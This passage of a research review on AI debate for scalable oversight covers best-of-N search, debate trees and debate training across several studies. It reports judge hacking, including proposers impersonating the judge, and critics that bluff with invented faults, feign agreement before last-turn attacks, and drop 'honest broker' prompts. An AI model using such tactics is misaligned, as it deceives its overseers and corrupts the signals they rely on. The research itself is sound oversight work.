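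*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of repeated sampling with newer models. An auditor model read short programs that had all passed their visible tests, though some failed hidden tests. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs, and 30.0% were flagged at least once in eight readings. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming one program in ten is faulty.

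| Search | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Flagged programs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight readings by one auditor | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17% |
| Twenty readings across three families of auditor | 48.2% | 36.0% | 13% |
| Four readings by a stronger model | 32.7% | 10.7% | 25% |

Pooling more readings found more faulty programs but made each flag less reliable. At four readings each, the stronger model flagged 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty programs than the first auditor, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Using a better model therefore helped more than sampling repeatedly from a weaker one, as in Khan's tournament. Dong also counts any objection serious enough to block a program, even if it misses the actual fault, so some flags on faulty programs may be right only by chance.

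Sampling cannot find a refutation that doesn't exist. Two model raters examined the faulty programs that all three families of auditor had missed, and judged that in about three quarters of them the written specification did not settle what the program should do. Something similar may be true of the debates where the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

Extra computation has a different effect when a reviewer can use it to check its suspicions. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can read the whole codebase and run programs. With this access, GPT-5 caught more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms. Even a small budget found many of the known faults, and further computation "mostly improves calibration and reduces false alarms". The test covered only faults that people had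 already confirmed, so it could not show whether the reviewer found new ones. In everyday use at OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

Trębacz and colleagues accept missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They consider an over-sensitive reviewer acceptable when its output is used only to train a model that writes code.

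The choice of reward also affects how often a model invents faults. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained models to repair programs. Rewarding a 4-billion-parameter model only for passing tests reduced how often it left correct programs alone from 30.6% to 19.3%. Rewarding precise edits as well raised the figure to 48.0%, even though the training data contained no correct programs.

In debate, search maximises the judge's approval, which a critic can win with an invented fault as well as a real one. The critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* seldom invented objections, and most of their errors came from endorsing wrong solutions. But those critics were free to agree with the proposer, and nobody searched for their most persuasive critique. A critic that must attack every solution will sometimes face a correct one, and best-of-N will then select the false objection that the judge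 finds most convincing.

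## Searching over both sides of a debate at once

A convincing false objection to a correct solution does little harm if the judge finds the objections to wrong solutions even more convincing. Arcadia Alignment tested whether this holds by searching over solutions and the attacks on them together. In its debates, a critic attacks the proposer's solution to an open-ended problem, and in some versions the proposer writes a rebuttal. Under the prompts, the critic may not admit that a solution is right, and the proposer may not admit that it is wrong.

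In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive-programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles with an unstated rule) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs software can check). Arcadia Alignment started with questions whose answers a computer can verify because it expects that if debate training fails on these, it will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. It kept questions that Sonnet solved in one to four of eight attempts, so that the search would have correct solutions to find and plenty of room to improve.

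Khan et al. and Kenton, Siegel et al. measured how often the judge was right. Arcadia Alignment instead measured proposer accuracy, which is how often the search selects a correct solution, because training is meant to produce a model that writes better solutions. The judge can misjudge many solutions and still be useful for this if it tends to score correct ones higher. For example, a judge that gives every correct solution 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8 approves them all, but choosing the highest score still picks a correct solution whenever there is one.

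### Fifty solutions, fifty critiques, twenty rebuttals

For each question, Sonnet writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge reads the problem and one exchange, and answers "yes" if it thinks the solution is correct or "no" if not. The proposer's score is

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the judge gives to each word. The average of this score is the proposer's win rate.

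The full tree has 50,000 complete exchanges. Generating it takes about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and costs about $500 per question, or one cent per call. The judge adds only about $3. One more turn with 20 replies to every rebuttal would need another million calls, costing roughly $10,000.

Every solution here faces real attacks instead of Khan and colleagues' dummy reply, so the search can work from the inside out, starting with the last turn:

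1. For each critique, rank the 20 rebuttals by the judge's score. The proposer wants a high score, so best-of-r gives most weight to the highest-ranked rebuttals. The weighted average is the critique's score.
2. For each solution, rank the 50 critiques by these scores. The critic wants a low score, so best-of-m gives most weight to the lowest. The weighted average is the solution's value.
3. Rank the 50 solutions by value, and let best-of-n give most weight to the highest.
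4. Add up the weights of the correct solutions. The total is the proposer accuracy.

The weights come from the rank formula for best-of-n, with the ranking reversed for the critic. In debates without a rebuttal, the judge scores each critique directly and the calculation starts at the second step. As m and n grow, and if the pool of text is large enough, the search approaches

$$\max_a\,\min_c\,J(a,c),$$

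where $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after critique $c$. The proposer picks the solution that best survives its strongest critique.

The formula works for any n, m and r, so researchers can increase the search on one side while holding the other fixed. Setting m to 1 gives an unoptimised critic, whose critiques all count equally. Arcadia Alignment tested the proposer up to best-of-20 and the critic up to best-of-10.

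### A small tree worked by hand

An invented example has three solutions, two critiques of each and no rebuttals. Only solution A is correct.

| Solution | Judge alone | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Value, unoptimised critic | Value, best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| B (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| C (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.325 |

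The unoptimised critic's column is a plain average. The best-of-2 critic draws two critiques at random, with replacement, and uses the more damaging one. It misses the more damaging critique only if both draws pick the other one, which happens with probability $\tfrac14$. Solution B is therefore worth $\tfrac34(0.10)+\tfrac14(0.80)=0.275$.

With three solutions, a best-of-10 proposer selects the top-ranked one with probability $1-(2/3)^{10}$, or 98%, and the second-ranked one nearly all the rest of the time. Its results depend on which solution is on top:

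| | Win rate, n=1 | Win rate, n=10 | Proposer accuracy, n=1 | Proposer accuracy, n=10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 73% | 90% | 33% | 2% |
| Unoptimised critic | 45% | 55% | 33% | 98% |
| Best-of-2 critic | 38% | 52% | 33% | 98% |

When the proposer searches for the solution the judge scores highest, without a critic, it wins more often but is correct less often, which is called judge hacking. Adding a critic gives the correct solution the highest score. Searching for harsher critiques then lowers every score, but the correct solution still ranks first, so the proposer's accuracy doesn't change.

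With slightly different scores, the critic's search would change which solution wins. If B scored 0.95 and 0.25 after its two critiques, its average of 0.60 would beat A, but the best-of-2 critic would cut B to 0.425 and A would win again. The search can also make the result worse. If one critique of A made a false but convincing objection, so that A scored 0.90 and 0.10, A would still lead with 0.50 against the unoptimised critic. The best-of-2 critic would cut A to 0.30, and the wrong solution C would win.

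### Accuracy with and without a critic

More search against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate on LiveCodeBench but lowered its accuracy. On ARC-AGI-1, more search raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge's score is sometimes good enough to guide search. The table shows how proposer accuracy changed with each addition to the debate. The last column compares debate with giving the proposer extra tokens to think before it answers.

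| Task | More search against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal as well | Debate or more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Lower accuracy | Higher | Higher still | Debate better |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Higher accuracy | Higher | Higher still | Debate better |
| miniF2F in Lean | Judge hacking | Higher | Lower | Thinking better |

On LiveCodeBench and Lean, the critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy, as in the small tree. The pattern was similar when Arcadia Alignment used GPT-5.4-mini or GLM-5.2 as debaters and DeepSeek-v4-Flash or Gemma4-12b as judges. It also held on a second set of 30 questions, chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. Rebuttals helped more on the random ARC questions than on the original ones.

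On Lean, the rebuttal raised the win rate and lowered accuracy, the opposite of the critic's effect. This may be because the judge cannot check much of what the debaters say about a Lean proof, though Arcadia Alignment did not test this explanation. A critic may object that a lemma does not exist in Lean's mathematical library, and the proposer is prompted to answer with the lemma's exact name and form. A judge that cannot open the library has to rely on what the two models say, and the proposer speaks last. In a dispute about a program, the judge can at least trace the code on a small input.

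To check whether debate helps only because the models write more, Arcadia Alignment had Sonnet write new solutions with a thinking budget equal to the combined length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, but on two of them more search against the judge still led to over-optimisation. On Lean, thinking was a better use of the tokens than debate, which fits a task where each step of a proof depends on the one before.

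This control matches the length of a single exchange, but not the compute used by the whole search. Debate with rebuttals uses 50 critiques and 1,000 rebuttals to value each solution, while the control gives each solution one longer train of thought. The comparison therefore shows that debate beats thinking longer before answering, on both code and ARC, but not that it beats every other way of using the same compute.

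### Searching for the harshest critique

The original argument for debate depends on both sides being strong, so a better critic should make the proposer more accurate. Arcadia Alignment found no such effect overall. On all three tasks, accuracy was about the same with a best-of-10 critic as with an unoptimised one, and optimising the rebuttal made no detectable difference either.

Arcadia Alignment examined this most closely on LiveCodeBench, where it varied the search on each side independently. In debates without rebuttals, optimising the critic had a noisy or slightly harmful effect. With rebuttals, it seemed to help a little once the proposer was also searching hard. To test this gain, the researchers recalculated it on many random resamples of the questions, solutions and critiques. The resulting 95% intervals were wide enough to include a modest benefit, no effect or a modest harm.

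A small benefit would be hard to detect for three reasons. A proposer that chooses between two solutions can't become very accurate even with a perfect critic, since both solutions may be wrong. A lightly optimised critic shifts the solutions' values too little to change which one ranks higher. A heavily optimised critic can change the ranking, but the estimate then depends on a few extreme critiques. Under best-of-10, the weights on 50 critiques are so uneven that the result is about as noisy as a plain average of nine or ten critiques.

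The small number of questions also adds noise. If optimising the critic typically raised or lowered accuracy on a question by 20 points, the average change over ten code questions would have a standard error of about 6 points.

A stronger critic may also have had little room to improve accuracy, because with a rebuttal the optimised proposer was already close to its maximum on LiveCodeBench and ARC. Arcadia Alignment suggests that critic optimisation may start to matter only when the proposer searches hard enough to exploit the unoptimised critic, as it had exploited the judge. In a few cases accuracy had begun to level off or fall as the proposer's search grew, which could be an early sign of the proposer exploiting the critic.

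### Averaging many critiques

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's study gives a more specific explanation by comparing two ways of using the same number of critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over the critiques gives a steadier estimate of a solution's quality, while choosing the harshest critique tests the solution against a stronger opponent. Averaging had a large effect, but choosing the harshest critique added very little, except on LiveCodeBench with both a critic and a rebuttal.

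Averaging scores over more critiques can make the correct solution win more often, even if no critique is better than any other. In an invented example, suppose a correct solution's score would average 0.1 higher than a wrong one's over all possible critiques, and individual scores are normally distributed around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one critique each, the correct solution scores higher 59% of the time. With ten critiques each, its average score is higher 77% of the time, and with fifty, 95%.

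This changes the meaning of the main result, because the "unoptimised" critic in Arcadia Alignment's study is the average of fifty critiques. The gain from adding a critic therefore already includes most of what averaging can offer, and a developer who generated only one critique of each solution should expect a smaller gain. According to the comment, this debate-like averaging has an advantage of about 20 percentage points, compared with earlier work in which elaborate consensus methods did no better than a simple majority vote.

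The null result may not carry over to training. In preliminary runs, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues left the critic untrained and found that debate did no better than training against the judge alone.

### A winning critique with the wrong number

Results also varied by question. On five of the ten code questions, accuracy rose as the critic became stronger. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to counterexamples, which are the easiest way to convince the judge that a program is wrong. Sonnet could compute them only some of the time, so searching over its critiques could find one with a correct counterexample.

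The published example, arc185_d, is the random-walk problem in which one critique gave 6 and another gave 4 for a true value of 5. In its general form, $N$ arms of $M$ points each meet at a centre, and the program must calculate how many steps a walker starting there takes, on average, to visit every point. Sonnet's program outputs

$$NM(NM+N-1).$$

Comments in the code show where this came from. Sonnet wrote down a formula, checked that it gave 20 for the one sample it tried, $N=2$ and $M=2$, and stopped. evima, in *D*, the official solution on the contest site AtCoder, shows that the answer is

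$$M^2\left[2N\left(1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1N\right)-1\right].$$

For a single arm, both formulas reduce to $M^2$, so no test with one arm can reveal the mistake. For two arms, the correct value is $5M^2$, but the program gives $4M^2+2M$. These are equal only when $M=2$, the sample Sonnet checked.

The simplest refutation is therefore $N=2$ and $M=1$, a centre with two endpoints. The walker's first step always reaches an endpoint. Let $E$ be the expected number of further steps to reach the other one. The walker takes one step back to the centre and a second step outwards. Half the time the second step reaches the new endpoint, and half the time it returns to the old one, where the situation is the same as before. So

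$$E=2+\tfrac12E,$$

which gives $E=4$ and a total of 5, against the program's $2\times1\times(2+2-1)=6$.

The weaker critique also got 6 for this input and concluded that the program had matched "accidentally again". Three of its other tests used a single arm and could not have refuted the program. It correctly suggested that the true formula involves a sum like $1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1N$, and it named another case that does refute the program, $N=3$ and $M=2$, where the program gives 48 and the true value is 40. But the critique said only that the answer "almost certainly differs from 48".

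The stronger critique rejected the formula on the basis of the sum $1+2+1=4$, and the judge's score fell from 0.59 to 0. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successfully computed counterexample, but 4 is as far below 5 as the weaker critique's sum is above it. The search selected the critique whose error happened to disagree with the program.

The selected critique led to the right verdict here because the program was wrong. But the judge evidently scored the critique more for clearly stating a contradiction than for the arithmetic behind it. If the program had correctly returned 5, the same faulty sum would have contradicted it just as clearly. A search that selects critiques by the judge's score cannot distinguish a correctly computed counterexample from a confident mistake.

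How much this matters depends on how often each kind of program attracts such claims. Suppose the judge rejects any program after a critique that claims a numerical contradiction. Let a critique of a wrong program contain such a claim with probability $d$, and a critique of a correct program contain a mistaken one with probability $e$. When the critic searches over $m$ critiques, the gap between the rejection rates of wrong and correct programs is

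$$(1-e)^m-(1-d)^m.$$

With $d=60\%$ and $e=10\%$, the results are:

| Critiques searched | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| 3 | 94% | 27% | 67 points |
| 10 | 99.99% | 65% | 35 points |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 96% | 4 points |

A little search makes the critic more useful, but a lot of search makes it nearly useless if the judge can't check the sums. Averaging many critiques would keep the 50-point difference however many the critic wrote, and measure it more precisely. This could be one reason averaging helped so much more than choosing the harshest critique.

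By contrast, critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* were free to agree with the proposer. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when a critic was added, while the share of correct solutions that it rejected stayed about the same. Those judges also usually checked the critic's claims, whereas the judge in the random-walk debate had little chance to do so because it gave a one-word answer.

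### A counterexample that the critics missed

On one code question, abc374_e, making the critic stronger lowered the proposer's accuracy. The question describes a factory where each stage can use two types of machine with different capacities and prices. The program must find the largest output a budget allows, which requires finding the cheapest mix of machines for a given target output.

Sonnet's program searches for the cheapest mix by comparing the cost at two points and discarding part of the range. This is reliable if the cost falls steadily to a minimum and then rises. But a factory can't buy half a machine, and rounding up to whole machines can make the cost rise and fall several times, so the program sometimes discards the cheapest mix. The strongest critique identified this flaw but didn't give an example input that makes the program fail.

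It came close with its first example, which used one machine that handles 2 products for 3 yen and another that handles 3 for 4 yen, with a target of 6 products. It gave the costs of using zero, one or two of the larger machines as 9, 7 and 8 yen, and said the program would handle this case. The true costs are 9, 10 and 8 yen. They rise and then fall, which is the problematic pattern described in the critique. The program still gets the right answer because there are so few options that it tries them all.

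Raising the target to 9 with the same machines breaks it:

| Larger machines bought | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest total cost, in yen | 15 | 13 | 14 | 12 |

The program compares one larger machine with two and, because 13 is less than 14, discards the option of buying three. It returns 13, though the true minimum is 12. For a factory with one stage and a budget of 12 yen, it therefore reports a maximum output of 8 when 9 is possible.

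AtCoder's official solution avoids the problem by trying more combinations. en_translator explains in *E* that three of the smaller machines here do the same work as two of the larger ones, so buying large numbers of both is never necessary. So the program can try every small number of one type and fill the rest with the other.

Arcadia Alignment concludes that even the best-of-10 critic could not produce a working counterexample. The critique had found the right flaw and the right machines, and needed only a larger target and correct arithmetic. The critic failed to generate the refutation, so no method of selecting among its critiques could have helped. If no critique contains a real counterexample, the harshest one is only the most persuasive, and it may lower a correct program's score as much as a wrong one's. That would explain how stronger criticism could lower accuracy, but the single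 published critique attacks a wrong program, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

The search also evaluates each critique as a whole, so it can reject a sound point along with the rest. The same critique listed an incorrect upper limit as a second flaw, but then described that limit as "correct in isolation". Its second worked example also had wrong costs.

### Debaters without reasoning and judges with one word

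These arithmetic errors arose partly because Arcadia Alignment turned off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money, as each question took more than 50,000 calls. The critic therefore had to look for a flaw while writing the text that the judge would read. A critic that could calculate first would probably find more real counterexamples and withdraw fewer false ones, so it might gain more from search. The null result is weak evidence about such critics.

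Limiting the judge to a one-word answer was also a compromise. The search needs finely graded scores to rank 50 solutions, and the probability of "yes" provides them with little compute. A judge that reasons before answering gives only a verdict, so the researchers would have to run it repeatedly and count the votes. Eight votes allow only nine possible scores, so many solutions would tie. Relying on probabilities also limited the choice of judges to models with public weights.

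Arcadia Alignment tried a reasoning judge on LiveCodeBench, with eight verdicts for each transcript. Accuracy improved when the proposer searched against the judge alone, but otherwise the results hardly changed. Critiques and rebuttals from Sonnet helped more than letting the weaker judge think for longer. These results make it less likely that the one-word format caused the null result, at least on the code questions. A reasoning judge might still have noticed that $1+2+1$ was the wrong sum in one debate.

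The researchers did not test how sensitive the results are to the debaters' prompts, and the ban on conceding may matter a good deal. Because the search treats each question separately, it also can't find a trick that fools the judge on every question, which a debater might learn through training. The researchers considered replacing the full tree with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only the most promising branches. That would make longer debates practical, but the researchers would have to fix the strength of each side before generating the text and could no longer compare a weak critic with a strong one on the same solutions.

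## Debaters trained to win compared with debaters improved by search

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) describes how Anthropic built debaters from Claude 2, first strengthening them with best-of-N sampling and then training them with reinforcement learning.

The debaters argued over QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Each wrote a single argument without reading its opponent's, because earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with each other over several rounds. During the search, a dummy argument stood in for the opponent's, and the judge selected the best candidate. Ratings rose with N, as Radhakrishnan had hoped, and Anthropic went ahead with training. A reader pointed out that ratings are almost certain to rise when the same judge selects the argument and decides the debate. Radhakrishnan agreed that the experiment was basically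 a sanity check, though it also tested whether the dummy argument was an acceptable shortcut.

In training, the model wrote an argument for each answer. The argument that the judge preferred earned a positive reward and the other a negative one, both in proportion to the gap between the judge's scores. Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, as search had, and a trained debater became even more persuasive when it could choose among several drafts. But the judge did not become clearly more accurate as the debaters' ratings rose. Radhakrishnan suspects that the models of the time were too weak for such a trend to appear.

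The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during the experiment because Anthropic also trained the judge on the correct answers. Without any arguments, the judge's accuracy stayed at about 67%. Before the judge had this training, debaters assigned the false answer learned the stylistic trick of granting that the true answer might appear correct "at first glance" and then dismissing it, which persuaded the judge. Training the judge alongside the debaters removed the problem.

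Optimisation can turn up damaging quotations for the false side of a debate as well as the true side. In one published debate, the debaters argued over the most foolproof way for a president to conduct an affair. According to the article, it is to give his aide an adjoining hotel room. The strongest debater, trained for 50 steps and using best-of-16, argued for the false answer, that he should get his wife's permission. It found no passage recommending this, but it did find a warning that Secret Service agents "might see through the charade", which counts against the true answer.

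### Training on pairs of speeches

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report that training debaters made a judge more accurate. Their debaters were a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, modified to read a whole story, and their judge was based on GPT-4-Turbo.

Their debaters began by imitating 2,574 speeches from earlier experiments. People wrote 564 of these, and Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debaters produced the other 2,010 using best-of-32. Most of the speeches the model first learned from had therefore already been selected by search, and its later training added to the effects of that search.

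The researchers then had the model debate itself and learn from the results:

1. One copy of the model writes two alternative opening speeches for its answer, and its opponent writes one.
2. Each alternative opening leads to its own second turn, in which the model again writes two speeches. This produces four complete debates.
3. The judge reads all four and states its confidence in the model's answer. Each second speech is scored by the debate it belongs to, and each opening by the average of the two debates that follow from it.
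4. Training makes the higher-scoring speech in each pair more likely.

Each question yielded three pairs for each side, so 1,252 questions gave 7,512 pairs. The researchers collected another 7,512 pairs from the improved model and trained the final version on both sets.

Keeping the better of two speeches is best-of-2. Search uses that speech in one debate and leaves the model unchanged, while training adjusts the model's weights to favor it, so the model tends to produce similar speeches on questions it has never seen. The training scores also come from debates with a real opponent, whereas Khan and colleagues' selector was given a dummy reply.

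The resemblance to best-of-2 is loose, because the training also takes account of how much better one speech is. Arnesen and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. If the two speeches lead to judge confidences of $r_0$ and $r_1$, the model should learn to prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(r_0-r_1)}},$$

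where $\gamma$ is 7. A second setting, $\beta$, is 0.5 and discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. Apart from a small extra term in the training objective, a model that fitted these targets perfectly would multiply the odds of the first speech over the second by

$$e^{(\gamma/\beta)(r_0-r_1)}.$$

If one speech leaves the judge 10 points more confident than another, training would multiply its probability relative to the other by about four. If the judge's confidence were normally distributed across speeches with a standard deviation of 10 points, the perfectly fitted model would end up with a KL divergence of about 1 nat from its starting point. Best-of-6 moves a debater roughly that far in one turn, while best-of-2 moves it only 0.2 nats.

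Debaters improved more when training used how much better one response was than another, not just which was better. In a preliminary comparison, two debaters trained on graded scores won 71% and 67% of their debates against one trained on plain better-or-worse labels. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so it ignores the size of the difference.

### A large gain in winning and a small gain in accuracy

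Training made the debater much more persuasive. Its expected win rate against an average checkpoint (a saved stage of training) rose from 31% to 67%. It beat the model it started from 82.5% of the time, a gain of about 270 points by the Elo formula. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, best-of-16 added about 210 points to GPT-3.5-Turbo and less to stronger models. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Arnesen and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue both sides of a question and gave the win to the one with the higher average confidence. Averaging removes some noise, which tends to raise the stronger debater's win rate.

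On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one that had only imitated earlier speeches (p < 10⁻⁶). Nobody had rewarded the debaters for helping the judge find the true answer, or trained the judge on their speeches.

Still, most of what the debaters learned seems to have helped both sides. Accuracy averaged 77% across the checkpoints, and around that level a rise of 4 percentage points means the true side's lead grew by about 40 Elo points. If training added 270 Elo points overall, it added roughly 290 to the true side and 250 to the false side.

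Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterward, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

### The test without refutation

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy, each more like debate than the last, to find out whether the debaters' replies to each other had helped. The table shows judge accuracy averaged over all checkpoints. The last two columns split the questions by whether the debater model, before it learned from pairs, chose the correct answer when asked which side it wanted to defend. It did so on 66% of the questions.

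| What the judge reads | All questions | Model chose correctly | Model chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate transcripts, with the two scores averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| A consultant for each answer, in one transcript | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing a case for each answer accounts for 4 points of the 9-point difference between one consultant and debate, and comparing the cases directly accounts for another 3. Only the last 2 points could come from refutation, since the consultants never see each other's arguments. Almost all of that difference comes from questions the model itself got wrong.

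Even those 2 points may not come from refutation. The consultants had trained to persuade a judge with no opponent present, so the last two rows differ in training as well as format. Arnesen and colleagues separated the effects of training and format by training new models for a single turn. With one turn each, a debate and a pair of consultants look the same to the judge, because nobody can reply. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent evidently taught the model to write more useful opening speeches.

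The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, which agrees with what Khan and colleagues and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found using debaters improved by search. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that either the debaters fail to refute each other in any meaningful way, or their refutations don't help the judge.

Their own example makes the first reading plausible. Two debaters argue about why a family in a story is travelling together. One quotes Reba's plan to build up a community on a new planet, and the other quotes Grampa boasting about his hundred million dollars. In the second turn, each accuses the other of misinterpreting the quotation. These replies look like refutations, but a judge who cannot read the story has little basis for deciding which accusation is fair.

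The change in how debaters used the story may explain more of the gain. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words than the one that had only imitated earlier speeches. Trained consultants quoted 70% less, although this trend was barely significant. In their second speech, 98% of what they quoted repeated the first. The judge can compare a debater's unsupported claim with an opponent's well-supported one, but a consultant faces no such comparison and so has less reason to look for evidence.

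Search also increased the number of verified quotations. Accuracy may have stayed flat in Radhakrishnan's earlier experiment at Anthropic because the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant throughout training, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Radhakrishnan used Claude 2, a stronger model with less to learn about quoting, and had the debaters write only one speech.

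The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge they had not trained against. The debate checkpoints' relative win rates with an unmodified GPT-4o as judge had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the training judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned some tricks specific to their own judge. This favours debate, but both judges were OpenAI models and may share weaknesses.

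### Training a model to write better solutions

Two studies from 2026 trained proposers and critics on open-ended maths problems. Like Arcadia Alignment, they measured proposer accuracy, because a developer would keep only the proposer after training.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the proposer could at the start, but the proposer soon overtook it. The rewards for each exchange came from eight independent verdicts on whether the proposer's final answer was correct.

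The researchers compared debate with two other ways of rewarding the proposer. In one, the judge read the solution without any critique. In the other, software checked the final answer against the correct one, which shows how well training could go without a judge. The table gives accuracy on problems not used in training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the judge's approval keeps rising |
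| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stays close to its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

At its peak, debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain is only 2 points, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. On tasks without an answer key, a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so would not know when to stop.

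The proposer's behaviour helps explain the decline without a critic. The proposer learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, and the judge often accepted them. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

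The curves need careful reading because debate also slowed the proposer's training. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and spent half of each batch on the critic. After the same number of steps, the proposer in a debate had therefore been optimised less than the proposer facing the judge alone. This may explain part of the delay in judge hacking, but probably not all of it. When the researchers matched proposers and critics from nearby stages of training, they found little sign that the critic improved after about 25% of the run, or the proposer after about 40%. Accuracy levelled off at about the same point as the proposer, and the late solutions still lacked the impersonation that had become dominant without a critic.

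Training on correct answers shows that the model could have improved further, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues say they don't know why it plateaued with debate.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of this experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Copies of Qwen3-30B debated problems from the MATH dataset, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged them. Proposer accuracy with debate finished between the results with the judge alone and with correct answers, as they had predicted. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly.

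These results come from one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the judge alone. They also did not test an untrained critic, so the experiment does not show whether training the critic helped.

### Critics that bluff

The proposers became more accurate in both studies, but the critics did not become more honest. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh and emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In four-turn debates, it learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct and then to denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and with the Llama judge, verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps.

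The proposer kept improving anyway. One likely reason is that training compares several attempts at the same problem. Wells and colleagues sampled eight debates on each question and subtracted the group's average reward from each debate's reward, so only differences within the group affected the update. Suppose the critic bluffs so well that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. In a group with four of each, the average reward is 6%. Correct solutions still do better than average and wrong ones do worse, so training makes correct solutions more likely.

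However, a judge in this state gives the proposer little to learn from. At those rates, the judge would reject all eight solutions about 60% of the time, and the proposer would learn nothing from those groups. If the critic eventually got the judge to reject correct and wrong solutions equally often, learning would stop.

The critic at Google DeepMind also began to bluff. Without a word limit, it exploited the judge, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. With a limit of 150 words, it often pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but it also objected to supposed ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. Later in training, it used bold type and capitals and claimed that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

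Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tolerate some of this behaviour because they care only about the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible, whatever its merits. The critic's task is also easier because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer must prepare for every possible attack.

Instructions did little to prevent bluffing. In one version, the researchers prompted the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. Similarly, a proposer told to give wrong answers did so at first, but correct answers won more often, and training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. Search can't override a prompt in this way, because every draft comes from the same unchanged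 model.

The two studies disagree about whether debate reduces or worsens judge hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that the problems used by Wells and colleagues were too easy for the debaters, which led the researchers to limit the debaters' private reasoning to 768 tokens. The visible turns had the same limit, or about 550 words, which gave the critic far more room to bluff than a 150-word limit would. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which give the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. The main experiment at Google DeepMind also had both features, so they cannot by themselves explain the difference.

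### Knowing the truth and conveying it

Because the critic's reward levelled off early, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. In one version, the critic earned its reward by correctly classifying each solution as correct or wrong, and it learned to do this well. In the other, it earned its reward only when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

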